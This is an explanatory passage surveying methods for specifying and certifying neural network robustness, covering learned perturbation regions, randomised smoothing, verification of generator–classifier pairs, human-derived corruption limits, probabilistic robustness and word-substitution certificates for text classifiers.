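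Sufficient likelihood requires the recorded image to be reasonably probable when codes are drawn at random from the ball. The measure is the average distance between x̃ and the images generated from such codes. This property matters most when the generator's images will be used as extra training data.

Two theorems connect these properties to the training objective. Both assume that training has brought the squared error and the KL term below certain limits for the pair in question. For the necessary subset property, suppose the squared error averages 0.01 over the encoder's codes, and take a ball that holds 90% of those codes. If every code in the ball gave an error above 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011, the overall average would exceed 0.01. At least one code in the ball must therefore give an error of at most about 0.011. The KL term limits how far the ball can be from the prior's centre, so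 a larger ball around that centre also contains this code.

The theorem on sufficient likelihood bounds the average error over random codes, but the bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the KL term. For the trained generators, this factor is probably so large that the theorem guarantees almost nothing, and the measured averages are better evidence.

### Digits, corruptions and lamps

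Wong and Kolter trained generators on three collections of images. The table gives mean squared errors on test pairs, and the last column gives the largest error that a search of the ball found.

| Images | Latent radius | Closest image | Average image | Furthest image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, moved and rotated | 14 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 28 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
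| Rooms under different lamps | 17 | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 |

(For the rooms, the paper's appendix appears to swap the last two figures.)

The MNIST changes have exact formulas, which would always give a better region than a learned one, so this experiment only tests the method. The digits could turn by up to 45° in either direction, shrink or grow by up to 30%, and move anywhere on a larger canvas. A generator trained on one changed copy of each digit matched the closest-image error of a generator trained on unlimited copies. Wong and Kolter also tried to learn the L∞ ball of radius 0.3, but the closest-image error stayed at 0.25 or more. This is unsurprising, since an L∞ change is described by 784 independent numbers and a rotation by only one.

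For CIFAR-10 they used 12 corruptions at the highest severity, including fog, snow, frost, several kinds of blur and JPEG compression. Programs had produced all of these from clean photographs, so formulas exist for them too, though not convenient ones. Wong and Kolter then trained classifiers and searched the ball for codes that caused mistakes. The three right-hand columns show the share of test images that the classifier still got right after a search within that latent radius:

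| Training | Clean images | Corrupted images | 2.7 | 3.9 | 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Against L∞ attacks | 89.7% | 71.2% | 60.2% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| On random images from the generator | 94.5% | 90.5% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| On the worst images from the generator | 94.6% | 90.3% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

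Training on the generator's images worked better than training on the corrupted images, even for three corruptions that neither the generator nor the classifier was trained on (89.9% against 85.0%). In the worst case, training against L∞ attacks helped more than training on the corruptions.

Only the third collection consists of recorded changes. It contains about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lightings. No lighting counts as the original, so Wong and Kolter paired random photographs of the same scene. The task was to label each pixel with its material, such as fabric, plastic or paper. A network trained under one fixed lighting labelled 37.2% of pixels correctly, but only 14.9% under the worst lighting found in the full ball. Training on all the recorded lightings raised these figures to 45.2% and 27.1%, and training on the generator's worst images raised them to 41.7%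 and 35.4%.

### A certificate from random codes

A search can miss harmful codes, so these figures are upper limits. To obtain certificates, Wong and Kolter use randomised smoothing, a method that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter had applied to pixel noise in 2019. It replaces the classifier's answer with a vote:

1. Pick many random codes from a bell curve centred on 0 with spread σ.
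2. Draw an image from x with each code, and classify it.
3. Answer with the most common class.

Shifting all the codes by a small amount changes the random images only slightly, so a clear majority cannot disappear at once. If the winning class has a probability p above one half, the vote stays the same for every shift smaller than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. In the brightness example, the network answers A for every code above −2. With σ = 1, a random code leads to A with probability 97.7%, and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2. Here the formula gives exactly the right radius.

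The certificate is statistical because Wong and Kolter estimate p from 10,000 random codes, using a lower limit that is correct with 99.9% confidence. In the brightness example, this limit would be about 97.2%, and the radius would shrink to about 1.9. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so 10,000 certificates could include about ten false ones. Even if all 10,000 images get the same class, the largest radius the method can certify is about 3.2σ, so larger radii require more noise.

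On CIFAR-10 with σ = 3.19, the vote had a certified accuracy of 39.4% at radius 3.9 and 0% at 10.2. At radius 2.7, the reported figure is 86.7%, the same as the accuracy on clean images, so either every correct answer received a certificate or the figure is a misprint. A radius of 3.9 covers most defocus blur and JPEG compression, but the codes for fog, snow and frost lie further out. For the rooms, the method certified 12.4% of pixels at radius 7.35, which includes the codes of half the recorded lighting changes.

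The certificate applies to the vote, not to the underlying network. The proof compares votes over images generated from the original x with shifted codes, but a camera supplies only the changed image x̃, so a deployed system would have to generate its random images from x̃. The two votes are the same if applying two changes in a row is equivalent to adding their codes. This holds for pixel noise and for the brightness generator, but CVAE training does not ensure it.

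### Verifying the generator and the classifier together

In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one behind DeepGame, train a CVAE as Wong and Kolter do. They put its generator in front of the classifier, as Semantify-NN does with its transformation layers, and try to prove that every code in the ball leads to the right class. A proof applies to the classifier itself and, because it uses no random votes, has no chance of sampling error.

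The main obstacle was the last layer of the generator. To keep brightness between 0 and 1, it usually applies the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which is a smooth S-shaped curve. Verifiers like Reluplex depend on ReLU's two straight pieces. An MNIST generator has 784 sigmoids, one per pixel, and a CIFAR-10 generator has 3,072. Wu and colleagues handle them in a loop:

1. Enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines.
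2. Run an existing verifier, Marabou, on the simplified network. If it finds no violation, the claim also holds for the real network, because the lines leave room for everything the sigmoids can do.
3. If it finds a violation, check whether the values fit the real sigmoids. If they do, the violation is real.
4. If they do not, add bounds with a kink that exclude the false violation, and return to step 2.

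The loop adds at most 30 bounds in the first round and doubles this limit each round after that, so most of the curves stay simple. For one pair of networks on sheared MNIST digits, the average proven radius was 0.104 with straight lines alone, 0.139 with the ReLUs split into cases, and 0.157 with the full loop.

They then tested several kinds of change on 100 correctly classified images each, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. These are some of the results for classifiers with ordinary training:

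| Images | Change | Certified at 0.1 | At 0.2 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST | shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST | scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that developers could use such counts to find the changes a network handles badly, though some certificates may be missing only because verification timed out. The radii are measured in multiples of the prior's spread, not in physical units. This spread varies with the image and the generator, so a radius of 0.1 does not correspond to a fixed number of degrees. The 51 certificates for rotation are therefore not comparable with DeepG's 87.8% for rotations of up to 30°.

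A further test with sheared digits compared four ways of training an MNIST classifier. Training on images from a generator that had learned the shear gave the best result, with 86.6% certified at radius 0.1, compared with 62.4% for ordinary training. Accuracy on random samples is a poor guide to what a verifier can prove. Two general-purpose methods had accuracies of 78.7% and 79.5% on the generator's images, but their certified shares were 37.0% and 73.8%.

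Despite the paper's title, programs produced all the changes in these experiments, including the fog. The method has not yet been used to prove anything about recorded weather. Robey, one of the four lead authors, reports the same numbers in a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), so the chapter is not independent confirmation.

### Images that do not belong in the region

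Wong and Kolter describe the region informally as the set of images that people consider equivalent to x. Neither of their tests checks whether the region fits this description. A region that contained every possible image would pass the necessary subset test with an error of 0, because it would always include the recorded image. Sufficient likelihood would count against such a region, but it is an average, so a few very bad images would hardly affect it.

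Wong and Kolter make this point themselves with a function that is 0 almost everywhere except for one narrow spike. If the spike is 100 high and 0.0002 wide at its base, the function's average over a standard normal distribution is less than 0.01. A generator with this error pattern would do very well in both tests but still produce a completely different image for a few codes. Random sampling would almost never find those codes, but a verifier has to include them in its proof.

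The furthest-image error is meant to measure how far the generator can stray. Wong and Kolter argue that a low value is not always desirable, since two rotated copies of a digit can have very different pixels. They are right, but this also means that the measure cannot detect a change of class. Tramèr and colleagues turned digits into different digits with much smaller changes, so someone has to look at the generated images to check whether their class has changed.

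Wong and Kolter looked at samples and found that even the worst CIFAR-10 images still resembled reasonable corruptions. For the rooms, however, they report that dark shadows begin to obscure the objects in the worst images from the full ball. A recorded photograph of fabric in the dark can still be labelled fabric because the label belongs to a real object in front of the camera, just as veriFIRE's fires are still fires when nobody can recognise them. But an image drawn from the generator shows the same object only if the generator has got the lighting right.

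Wu and colleagues accept that their guarantee is only as good as the generator. They point out that a failed proof produces a counterexample, which someone can examine to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. A successful proof produces no image to examine, so if the generator turns a few 3s into 8s and the classifier labels them all 3, nobody notices. Wu and colleagues therefore want people to check the generator's changes as well as the counterexamples, much as verification teams in industry keep revising specifications with the engineers who build the product.

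Checking is much easier if the region has only one dimension. In *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) certify networks along single directions in the latent space. One direction might open a person's eyes and another might add rain. The codes along each direction form a line segment, and a person can look through the resulting images in order, as with the angles of a rotation. A ReLU network turns a line segment into a chain of line segments, which a verifier can compute exactly with far less work than it would need for a ball.

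In an ordinary generator, moving in one direction can change several features at once or change a feature abruptly. Yuan and colleagues found that moving along one axis of a well-known generator changed both a dog's orientation and its posture. They also warn that when a generator fills in the steps between an image and a copy rotated by 30°, one of the steps may be rotated by 90°. They retrain generators so that each direction changes one feature gradually. In 10,000 checks on shifted, rotated, resized and sheared images, every intermediate image stayed within the expected range. They could not run this check for weather, artistic style or facial features, because no ground truth exists for these. Their proof that the segment contains exactly the right images assumes that the retraining fully succeeded.

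Yuan and colleagues also state that their tool cannot certify changes missing from the generator's training data. If all the training faces have closed eyes, an attacker could still use a face with open eyes. The researchers do not expect this to mislead users, who can add the missing images and retrain. This is reasonable if users have thought of the change, but otherwise they have no reason to collect the images.

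### Choosing the latent radius

Wong and Kolter set the radius by encoding every pair in a validation set, measuring how far each code's mean is from the prior's centre, and taking the largest distance. The resulting ball includes the codes of all the validation pairs, but also changes that nobody recorded. They accept this because, for resisting attacks, they consider a region that is too large generally better than one that is too small.

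This preference is sensible for training but more doubtful for certificates, since a larger ball is harder to verify and more likely to contain images of another class. Because the radius is a maximum, it also depends on the most extreme pair. On CIFAR-10 the radius is 28, but half the recorded corruptions have codes within 3.9.

The gap is even wider by volume. The codes for the rooms have 256 numbers, and the full radius is 17. The ball of radius 7.35, which includes half of the recorded changes, takes up about one part in 10⁹³ of the full ball. When a verifier proves a claim for the full ball, almost all of the codes it covers are therefore further out than a typical recorded change.

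Still, a radius that covers half of the recorded lighting changes is more meaningful than an L∞ radius of 8/255, which researchers keep using so that results are comparable. But the first radius depends on which changes people recorded, and here the photographers chose the 25 lightings.

*VeriFlow* (2024) sets the size of the region differently. It uses a flow model, a generator that can also calculate how probable an image is. The user chooses a threshold, and the region contains every input whose probability under the model is above it. The model is designed so that linear limits on the codes define this region, which makes it easy to describe to a verifier. *VeriFlow* uses such regions for claims about typical inputs in general, such as that a network is confident whenever it classifies a typical image as a 0 or a 9. The threshold excludes strange images, but a probable image can still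 belong to another class.

### Newer generators

Researchers still use Wong and Kolter's kind of certificate. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compares standard classifiers with classifiers that first identify concepts and then use them to choose a class. It does this by applying randomised smoothing to a generator's codes. For changes to the concepts, it flips concepts at random instead of adding noise to the codes, and certifies how many flips can occur without changing the result of the vote.

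Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, have so far mostly been used in this field for purposes other than defining which images belong in the region. In the work that *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) builds on, a diffusion model cleans up noisy images before the classifier labels them and the labels are put to a vote, and the region is still an L2 ball in pixel space. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses them to supply extra training images and internal features, which made classifiers more robust on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

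A diffusion model could probably generate more convincing fog than a small CVAE. But it runs a large network many times for each image, and a proof about the generator and classifier together would have to cover every run. Even with small generators, Wu and colleagues could verify only classifiers smaller than the popular designs.

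## Car images and limits measured on people

The 30° limit for rotated digits and the 8/255 radius for colour photographs are standard mainly because earlier papers used them. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set their limits by testing people instead. They altered photographs by different amounts, found how much change it took before people made more mistakes recognising cars, and required classifiers to tolerate the same range.

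### Choosing changes from a hazard checklist

Hu and colleagues used CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 things that can go wrong in computer vision, to decide which changes matter for safety. The checklist covers the light source, the air, the object, the observer (usually a camera) and the algorithm. Each entry names one of these stages, a property of that stage and a way the property can deviate. Entry 1018, for example, concerns a problem with the camera's focus, which defocus blur can simulate. They kept 954 entries and dropped those about algorithms, multiple observers and time, because altering a single image cannot represent them.

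They then compared the checklist with 50 ready-made image transformations from two software collections. Of these, 45 matched an entry, and 31 of the 45 could vary continuously. They kept one transformation per entry, which left eight: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression, colour jitter and shifts in the red, green and blue values.

The checklist gives a reason to include each change regardless of how well networks handle it. But the eight transformations represent only a few of the 954 entries, and Hu and colleagues tested each one alone, so combinations such as a frosted lens at dusk are not covered. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) tries to fill this gap by deriving requirements from combinations of factors that degrade a sensor's images.

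### A common scale for visible change

A brightness setting means different things for different photographs. Brightening a dark picture can make a car easier to see, while the same setting can wash out a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the visual change Δv between an original x and its altered version x′, using two existing metrics of image quality:

- Δv(x, x′) = 0 if VSNR(x, x′) is infinite or VIF(x, x′) > 1
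- Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise

VSNR (visual signal-to-noise ratio) is infinite if the metric predicts that people cannot see the change. VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original image's visual information remains after the change. It is 1 for a perfect copy and above 1 if the change improves the picture, as extra contrast sometimes does. In one of the paper's examples, a brightened photograph of a car has a Δv of 0.507, and a heavily blurred version has 0.985.

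For a transformation T with parameter c and a limit t, this gives the region

η(x) = { T(x, c) : Δv(x, T(x, c)) ≤ t }.

The permitted range of c now varies from picture to picture, whereas every digit in the rotation experiments had the same range of angles.

### How much change people tolerated

About 2,000 people took part in the experiment through Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then saw a noise pattern, and then chose "car" or "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. For each transformation, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet pictures and collected five answers per picture, 80,000 in total. They repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10 pictures for four of the transformations.

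To estimate a limit, they sorted the pairs by Δv, divided them into intervals and smoothed the results. The correctness limit is the Δv at which people's accuracy first falls significantly below their accuracy on the originals, according to a binomial test. The prediction limit is the Δv at which people give the same answer for the altered picture as for the original significantly less often than they do for the 5% of pairs that differ least.

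| Change | ImageNet: correctness | ImageNet: prediction | CIFAR-10: correctness | CIFAR-10: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | | |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | | |
| Red, green and blue shifts | 0.82 | 0.67 | | |
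| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | | |

(For brightness on ImageNet, the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead.)

People still recognised cars when blur had removed almost all the information that VIF measures, but they began to fail at half that Δv for colour jitter. If Δv measured how hard a picture is to recognise, the limits in each column would be roughly equal. It is only a proxy for human perception, so each kind of change needs its own experiment.

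The limits are also uncertain. With only two possible answers, people who are right about most originals cannot change many answers without making more mistakes, so the two limits should be close. The gap of almost 0.5 for contrast is probably mostly due to noise in the estimates. Hu and colleagues checked the limits by recomputing the curves from random subsets of 60% of the pictures, and found no significant differences. This is weak evidence, because each subset contains most of the full set.

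The limit also depends on the amount of data. If people are right about 95% of the originals, a drop of about 3 percentage points is significant with 250 answers in an interval, but with 25 answers the drop has to be about 11 points. People would therefore tend to appear more tolerant of change in a smaller experiment, which would make the requirement on the classifier stricter.

### Thirteen networks that failed

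The two requirements compare a classifier with itself:

- Correctness: its accuracy on altered pictures up to the correctness limit must be at least its accuracy on the originals.
- Prediction: it must keep its answer up to the prediction limit at least as often as it does for the smallest changes.

For frost on ImageNet pictures, the classifier must therefore be as accurate up to a Δv of 0.84 as it is without frost. Up to a Δv of 0.91, it must keep its answers as often as it does when the frost is barely visible.

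The human data determine only the range of changes, not how well the classifier must perform within that range. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, ResNet50 classifies a third of the originals and a third of the brightened pictures correctly, so it meets the correctness requirement. It fails the prediction requirement because its output stays the same for all three of the least altered pictures but for only five of the six overall. A classifier that always outputs "not a car" would meet the prediction requirement, and it would also meet the correctness requirement if cars were as common among the altered pictures as among the originals.

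Hu and colleagues tested 13 pretrained networks, and none met either requirement with 95% confidence. Some drops in accuracy were large, such as that of a CIFAR-10 network called RLAT, which fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. Many of the ImageNet networks lost less than half a percentage point, and several gave unchanged answers slightly more often than required.

Those small failures come partly from the test. A network passes only if its drop in accuracy plus 1.645 times the drop's standard error is no greater than 0. For ResNet50 and Gaussian noise, the drop was 0.45 points and the standard error 0.61. With that standard error, ResNet50 would have to score 1 point higher on noisy pictures than on clean ones. It already classified 99.53% of the clean pictures correctly, so even a perfect score on the noisy ones would have been only 0.47 points better. A network fails unless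 the data rule out a drop, whereas the limits for people extend until the data show one.

The existing benchmarks ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C apply each corruption at five preset strengths, which cover some of the human ranges only partly and go beyond others. On CIFAR-10-C, RLAT had the highest accuracy of seven networks under JPEG compression, but it came fifth on Hu and colleagues' correctness requirement. A related network came second on both the benchmark and the correctness requirement, but last at keeping its answers. It changed 6.4% of them, while RLAT changed 2.3%, a difference that a benchmark measuring only accuracy cannot detect.

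### Full curves and object detection

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) dropped the cut-off in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. They collected answers from 7,718 people for 14 corruptions and 16 classes, and plotted accuracy against Δv from 0 to 1 for both people and networks. The area under each curve is the average accuracy if every degree of change is equally likely. Since this method compares a network directly with people, a network that is wrong from the start can no longer do well just by staying consistent.

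No network matched human accuracy over the full range, and the largest gaps were for blur. For Gaussian noise, the three best networks did better than people once Δv exceeded 0.85. Shen and colleagues also found that ImageNet-C covered only 33% to 59% of the Δv scale, depending on the corruption, and contained almost no noisy pictures with Δv below 0.5.

Four kinds of noise affected people in much the same way, and five kinds of blur were also similar to one another, so one experiment could provide data for every kind in a group. Networks reacted differently to kinds of noise that people found equally difficult. When the noise was heavy, networks did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise.

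A car also has to find objects before it can classify them. In *DecompoVision*, Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023) split detection into locating an object and classifying it, and measured people's performance on each step. A detector's precision is the product of its precision on the two steps, so if neither falls, the overall precision cannot fall. But the overall precision can also stay the same when one step gets worse. If precision drops from 0.80 to 0.75 for locating and rises from 0.90 to 0.96 for classifying, the product is 0.72 both times.

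Two detectors had the same average precision for people, 0.39, but differed when locating and classifying were tested separately. On a scale from 0 to 1, one scored 0.77 on the locating requirement and 0.84 on the classifying requirement, while the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. The human data for detection cover only frost and brightness, according to the paper's supplementary page *Human Experiment*.

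### An average instead of every input

A single adversarial example refutes a claim of pointwise robustness. Hu and colleagues instead set two requirements on averages over many photographs and random changes, and check them by testing samples. A network can meet both requirements and still misclassify a particular car under light frost, if it does well enough on other pictures.

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, gives a definition between the two. The probabilistic robustness of a classifier f at x is

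PR(x) = the probability that f(x′) = f(x),

where x′ is a random input from the region. This still concerns one point, but allows some failures. Averaging PR over all the inputs a system may receive gives a property of the whole classifier, much like Hu and colleagues' prediction requirement.

If each pixel of (0.6, 0.4) can change independently by up to 0.15, the two-pixel network is unsafe. But if all these changes are equally likely, it still outputs A for 17 out of 18 of them, so PR is about 94.4%. If both pixels always brighten or darken together, PR is 100%. PR therefore depends on how likely each change is, as well as which changes are possible.

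Zhao argues that the worst case is often irrelevant when nobody is attacking the system, and that safety engineers already work with acceptable failure rates. Standards for critical systems limit failures per hour or per demand, and a measured failure rate is easier to compare with those limits than the existence of one adversarial example. Robey adds that training against the worst case is overly conservative, and that control theory also uses guarantees that hold with high probability. Because sampling only requires running the network, it also works for networks and changes that no verifier can handle.

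However, someone has to specify the probabilities. Hu and colleagues assume that every parameter setting is equally likely, though they acknowledge that heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for cases where the probabilities are unknown. Zhao had noted that probabilistic robustness lacked a standard benchmark, and *PRBench* (2025) offers one.

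Random testing can also miss rare failures. If 5,000 random changes produce no failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.06%. For a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, that could still mean a failure every minute. Special sampling methods can estimate much smaller rates, but the estimates still depend on the probabilities assumed for the changes.

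An average can also hide a concentrated weakness, so some researchers use measures that focus on the worst outcomes. One such measure, conditional value at risk, averages over only the worst changes, such as the worst 5%. In the two-pixel example, all of the worst 5% lead to B, so the failure rate by this measure is 100% instead of 5.6%.

A limit on the failure rate is a sensible requirement for frost, because frost patterns aren't chosen to fool the classifier, but it offers little protection from an attacker, who can search for the failures that random sampling misses. Zhao accepts this and considers worst-case robustness the relevant property for security.

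A proof could still use the human limits. For a change with one parameter, such as brightness, an engineer could find which settings keep Δv below the limit for a given photograph and have a verifier check that range. But the limit is an average over people and pictures, so it does not ensure that the car in that photograph is still recognisable at every setting in the range.

### People as the standard

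People disagree about what some pictures show, so an average limit gives little information about those pictures. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes digits generated to cause such disagreement, and reports 116,715 usable answers from 246 participants on almost 20,000 of them.

The answers also depend on how long people look. Hu and colleagues used 200 milliseconds to make the comparison with networks fair, but someone with more time might recognise a car through heavier frost. With less time, small changes designed to fool networks can mislead people too. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reports this effect in 38 participants, who saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had changed the pictures by up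 to 32 of the 255 brightness levels to make ten networks choose the wrong class.

People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. To check that the changes did more than reduce image quality, Elsayed and colleagues also flipped each pattern upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped patterns caused fewer mistakes than the upright ones. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog. They chose the networks' class more often than chance.

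Elsayed and colleagues argue that they fooled people without changing the true class, because people with unlimited time generally still gave the original answer. They thus treat the answers of unhurried viewers as the true class. Hu and colleagues' limits come from hurried viewers, whose answers may be a worse guide to it.

Looking for longer does not remove the effect completely. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), people saw two altered versions of the same picture with no time limit and were asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Even when brightness changed by at most 2 levels, they chose the version that networks scored as more cat-like about 52% of the time, slightly more than chance. A network that had not been used to make the pictures chose that version 85.3% of the time.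 People also made few mistakes when asked to name the object, even with changes of 16 levels, so this result gives little reason to doubt that images within a small ball share the same label.

Researchers disagree about how similar human and machine errors are. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict how a network will label a strange picture. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* argues that much of this agreement comes from people making educated guesses from a short list of answers, and finds that the agreement falls almost to chance under better controls.

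Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a much larger effect. They asked people to sort pictures into nine animal categories after seeing each for 200 milliseconds. Random changes with an L2 norm of up to 30 hardly affected the answers, and changes designed to fool an ordinary network hardly affected them either. An L2 change of 30, spread evenly over the picture, shifts each pixel by about 20 of the 255 brightness levels.

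Gaziv and colleagues designed changes of the same size using a network trained to resist attacks, and about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When they chose the new category in advance, people gave that answer 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. The ball around a picture of a dog can therefore contain pictures that people call a cat or a frog, just as balls around handwritten digits contain other digits.

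Hu and colleagues' experiment could not reveal such pictures, because it applied changes at random. People tolerated random noise up to a Δv of 0.91, but they might not tolerate every noise pattern up to that value. Before using 0.91 as the limit for a pointwise claim, someone would have to search for the noise patterns that mislead people most.

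## Sentences with replaced or reworded text

A sentence cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount, as the brightness of a photograph can. The smallest edit replaces, adds or removes one character, and even that can change the meaning, as when "now" becomes "not". Researchers who verify text classifiers can choose a region of texts, as they would choose a set of rotated images, or a region of the numbers that represent the texts. The second kind of region suits existing verifiers better but is harder to interpret.

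### Text as vectors

A text classifier first uses an embedding to convert words into vectors, which are lists of numbers. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, is available with 300 numbers per word. Other embeddings convert a whole sentence into one vector. Embeddings are learned from large collections of text, and words that appear in similar contexts usually get similar vectors.

A norm ball around an image contains only images, since every list of pixel values is a picture, even if it shows only noise. A norm ball around a word vector is defined the same way, but almost all the vectors in it are ones that no text produces, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words has only 50,000 vectors and the ball contains infinitely many.

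Suppose the two-pixel network classifies one-word film reviews, where A means positive, and "good" has the vector (0.6, 0.4), "nice" has (0.7, 0.5) and "fine" has (0.6, 0.3). The L∞ ball of radius 0.1 around "good" contains all three words, and the network classifies each of them as A. The ball also contains (0.5, 0.5), which the network classifies as B, so the network is not robust over the ball. If no word has that vector, the proof of robustness fails because of an input that no one can type.

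### Three definitions of robustness for text

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, separate these cases. (Kwiatkowska is also one of DLV's authors.) A classifier f has local continuous robustness at an embedded text x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every vector x′ within distance ε of x.

It has local discrete robustness if the same holds for every x′ in the ball that is the embedding of a list of words with as many words as the original. Continuous robustness implies discrete robustness, because the discrete region is part of the ball. The reverse does not hold in general, as the one-word reviews show.

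Both definitions exclude most paraphrases. A classifier that is robust around "the movie was good" may have to classify "the film was nice" correctly, but not "an enjoyable thriller", which has three words instead of four and is therefore outside the region for every ε.

The regions can also include words that should change the classification. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts, so many embeddings place them close together. If (0.5, 0.5) were the vector for "bad" in the example, the network would be right to change its answer there, and a network that passed the test would misclassify "bad".

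La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's alternative, local semantic robustness, uses a linguistic rule to produce new texts from a given one. The model is robust if its average accuracy on the new texts is at least p − τ, where p is its accuracy on the task and τ is a small tolerance. The rule may reverse the true class. For example, shallow negation turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good" or "a bad film", and the classifier must then change its answer.

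This definition compares each answer with the true class of the changed input, as Diochnos and colleagues also preferred. A sentence template with gaps for words like "thriller" or "boring" determines each label, so the labels are only as reliable as the templates. One template counts "This horror movie is not extremely boring" as positive, though a reader might call it lukewarm. The requirement concerns an average, as do Hu and colleagues' requirements for car images.

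La Malfa and Kwiatkowska state that discrete robustness is a special case of semantic robustness, since a rule can replace words with their neighbours. This holds if the model must classify every new text correctly, with p = 1 and τ = 0. Continuous robustness is not a special case, because rules produce texts and most vectors in a ball do not correspond to any text.

### Negation, mixed feelings and sarcasm

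To test these ideas, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained classifiers on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. They trained 20 networks of each of four small designs, with about 40,000 parameters per network. They also tested BERT, a much larger language model that was trained on a large amount of other text before it was trained on the reviews.

| Network | SST-2 test set | Shallow negation | Mixed sentiment | Sarcasm |
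|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 89.9% | 40.3% | 47.1% | 51.4% |
| Convolutional | 90.8% | 40.3% | 49.9% | 46.8% |
| LSTM (reads words in order) | 91.0% | 47.7% | 51.1% | 55.8% |
| Self-attention | 89.6% | 47.9% | 54.9% | 52.4% |
| BERT | 90% | 79.3% | 69.7% | 84.6% |

The small networks classified about 90% of ordinary test sentences correctly, but did about as well as guessing on all three kinds of sentence. BERT had the same test accuracy but did much better on these three kinds, which La Malfa and Kwiatkowska attribute mainly to its pretraining. Adding examples of negation to the training data raised the LSTM's accuracy on negation to 63.9%, but the fully connected and convolutional networks hardly improved.

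They then trained networks for continuous robustness with interval bounds. The fully connected networks fell from 47.1% to 29.2% on mixed sentiment at ε = 0.001. The convolutional networks improved from 37.5% to 49.5% on negation, which is still no better than guessing. The radii were at most 0.01 in an embedding about 3.17 across, so the balls probably contained few other words. The experiment is good evidence that robustness in such balls does not help with negation, but it does not test training against real word substitutions.

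### Ten boxes instead of 60 million sentences

A word substitution set lists the permitted replacements for each word in a text. It is a manipulation set Δ in which each manipulation replaces one word, and the region contains every combination of replacements. If each word in a ten-word sentence has five substitutes, there are six options per position, including the original word, and the region contains 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 sentences. A classifier that processes 1,000 sentences a second would need about 17 hours to check them all. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of 10³¹ variants in its experiments on IMDB film reviews, which can be hundreds of words long.

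Their method covers all the variants at once. For each position in the text, it finds the smallest box that contains the vectors of the original word and its substitutes. In each coordinate, the box runs from the lowest value among these vectors to the highest. The method then passes these interval bounds through the network, as is done for images.

In the one-word example, the box around "good", "nice" and "fine" runs from 0.6 to 0.7 in the first coordinate and from 0.3 to 0.5 in the second. Interval bounds guarantee a margin of at least 0.1 throughout the box, so the proof succeeds. The proof failed for the ball of radius 0.1, although both regions contain the same three words.

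Boxes still include vectors without words, and they can fit the words badly. Jia and colleagues therefore trained an extra layer that rearranges the word vectors before the boxes are drawn. Without this step, no convolutional network they trained reached more than 52.2% certified accuracy on their development set. With it, they obtained these results for convolutional networks on 1,000 IMDB test reviews:

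| Training | Correct after a search for harmful substitutions | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly substituted words | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

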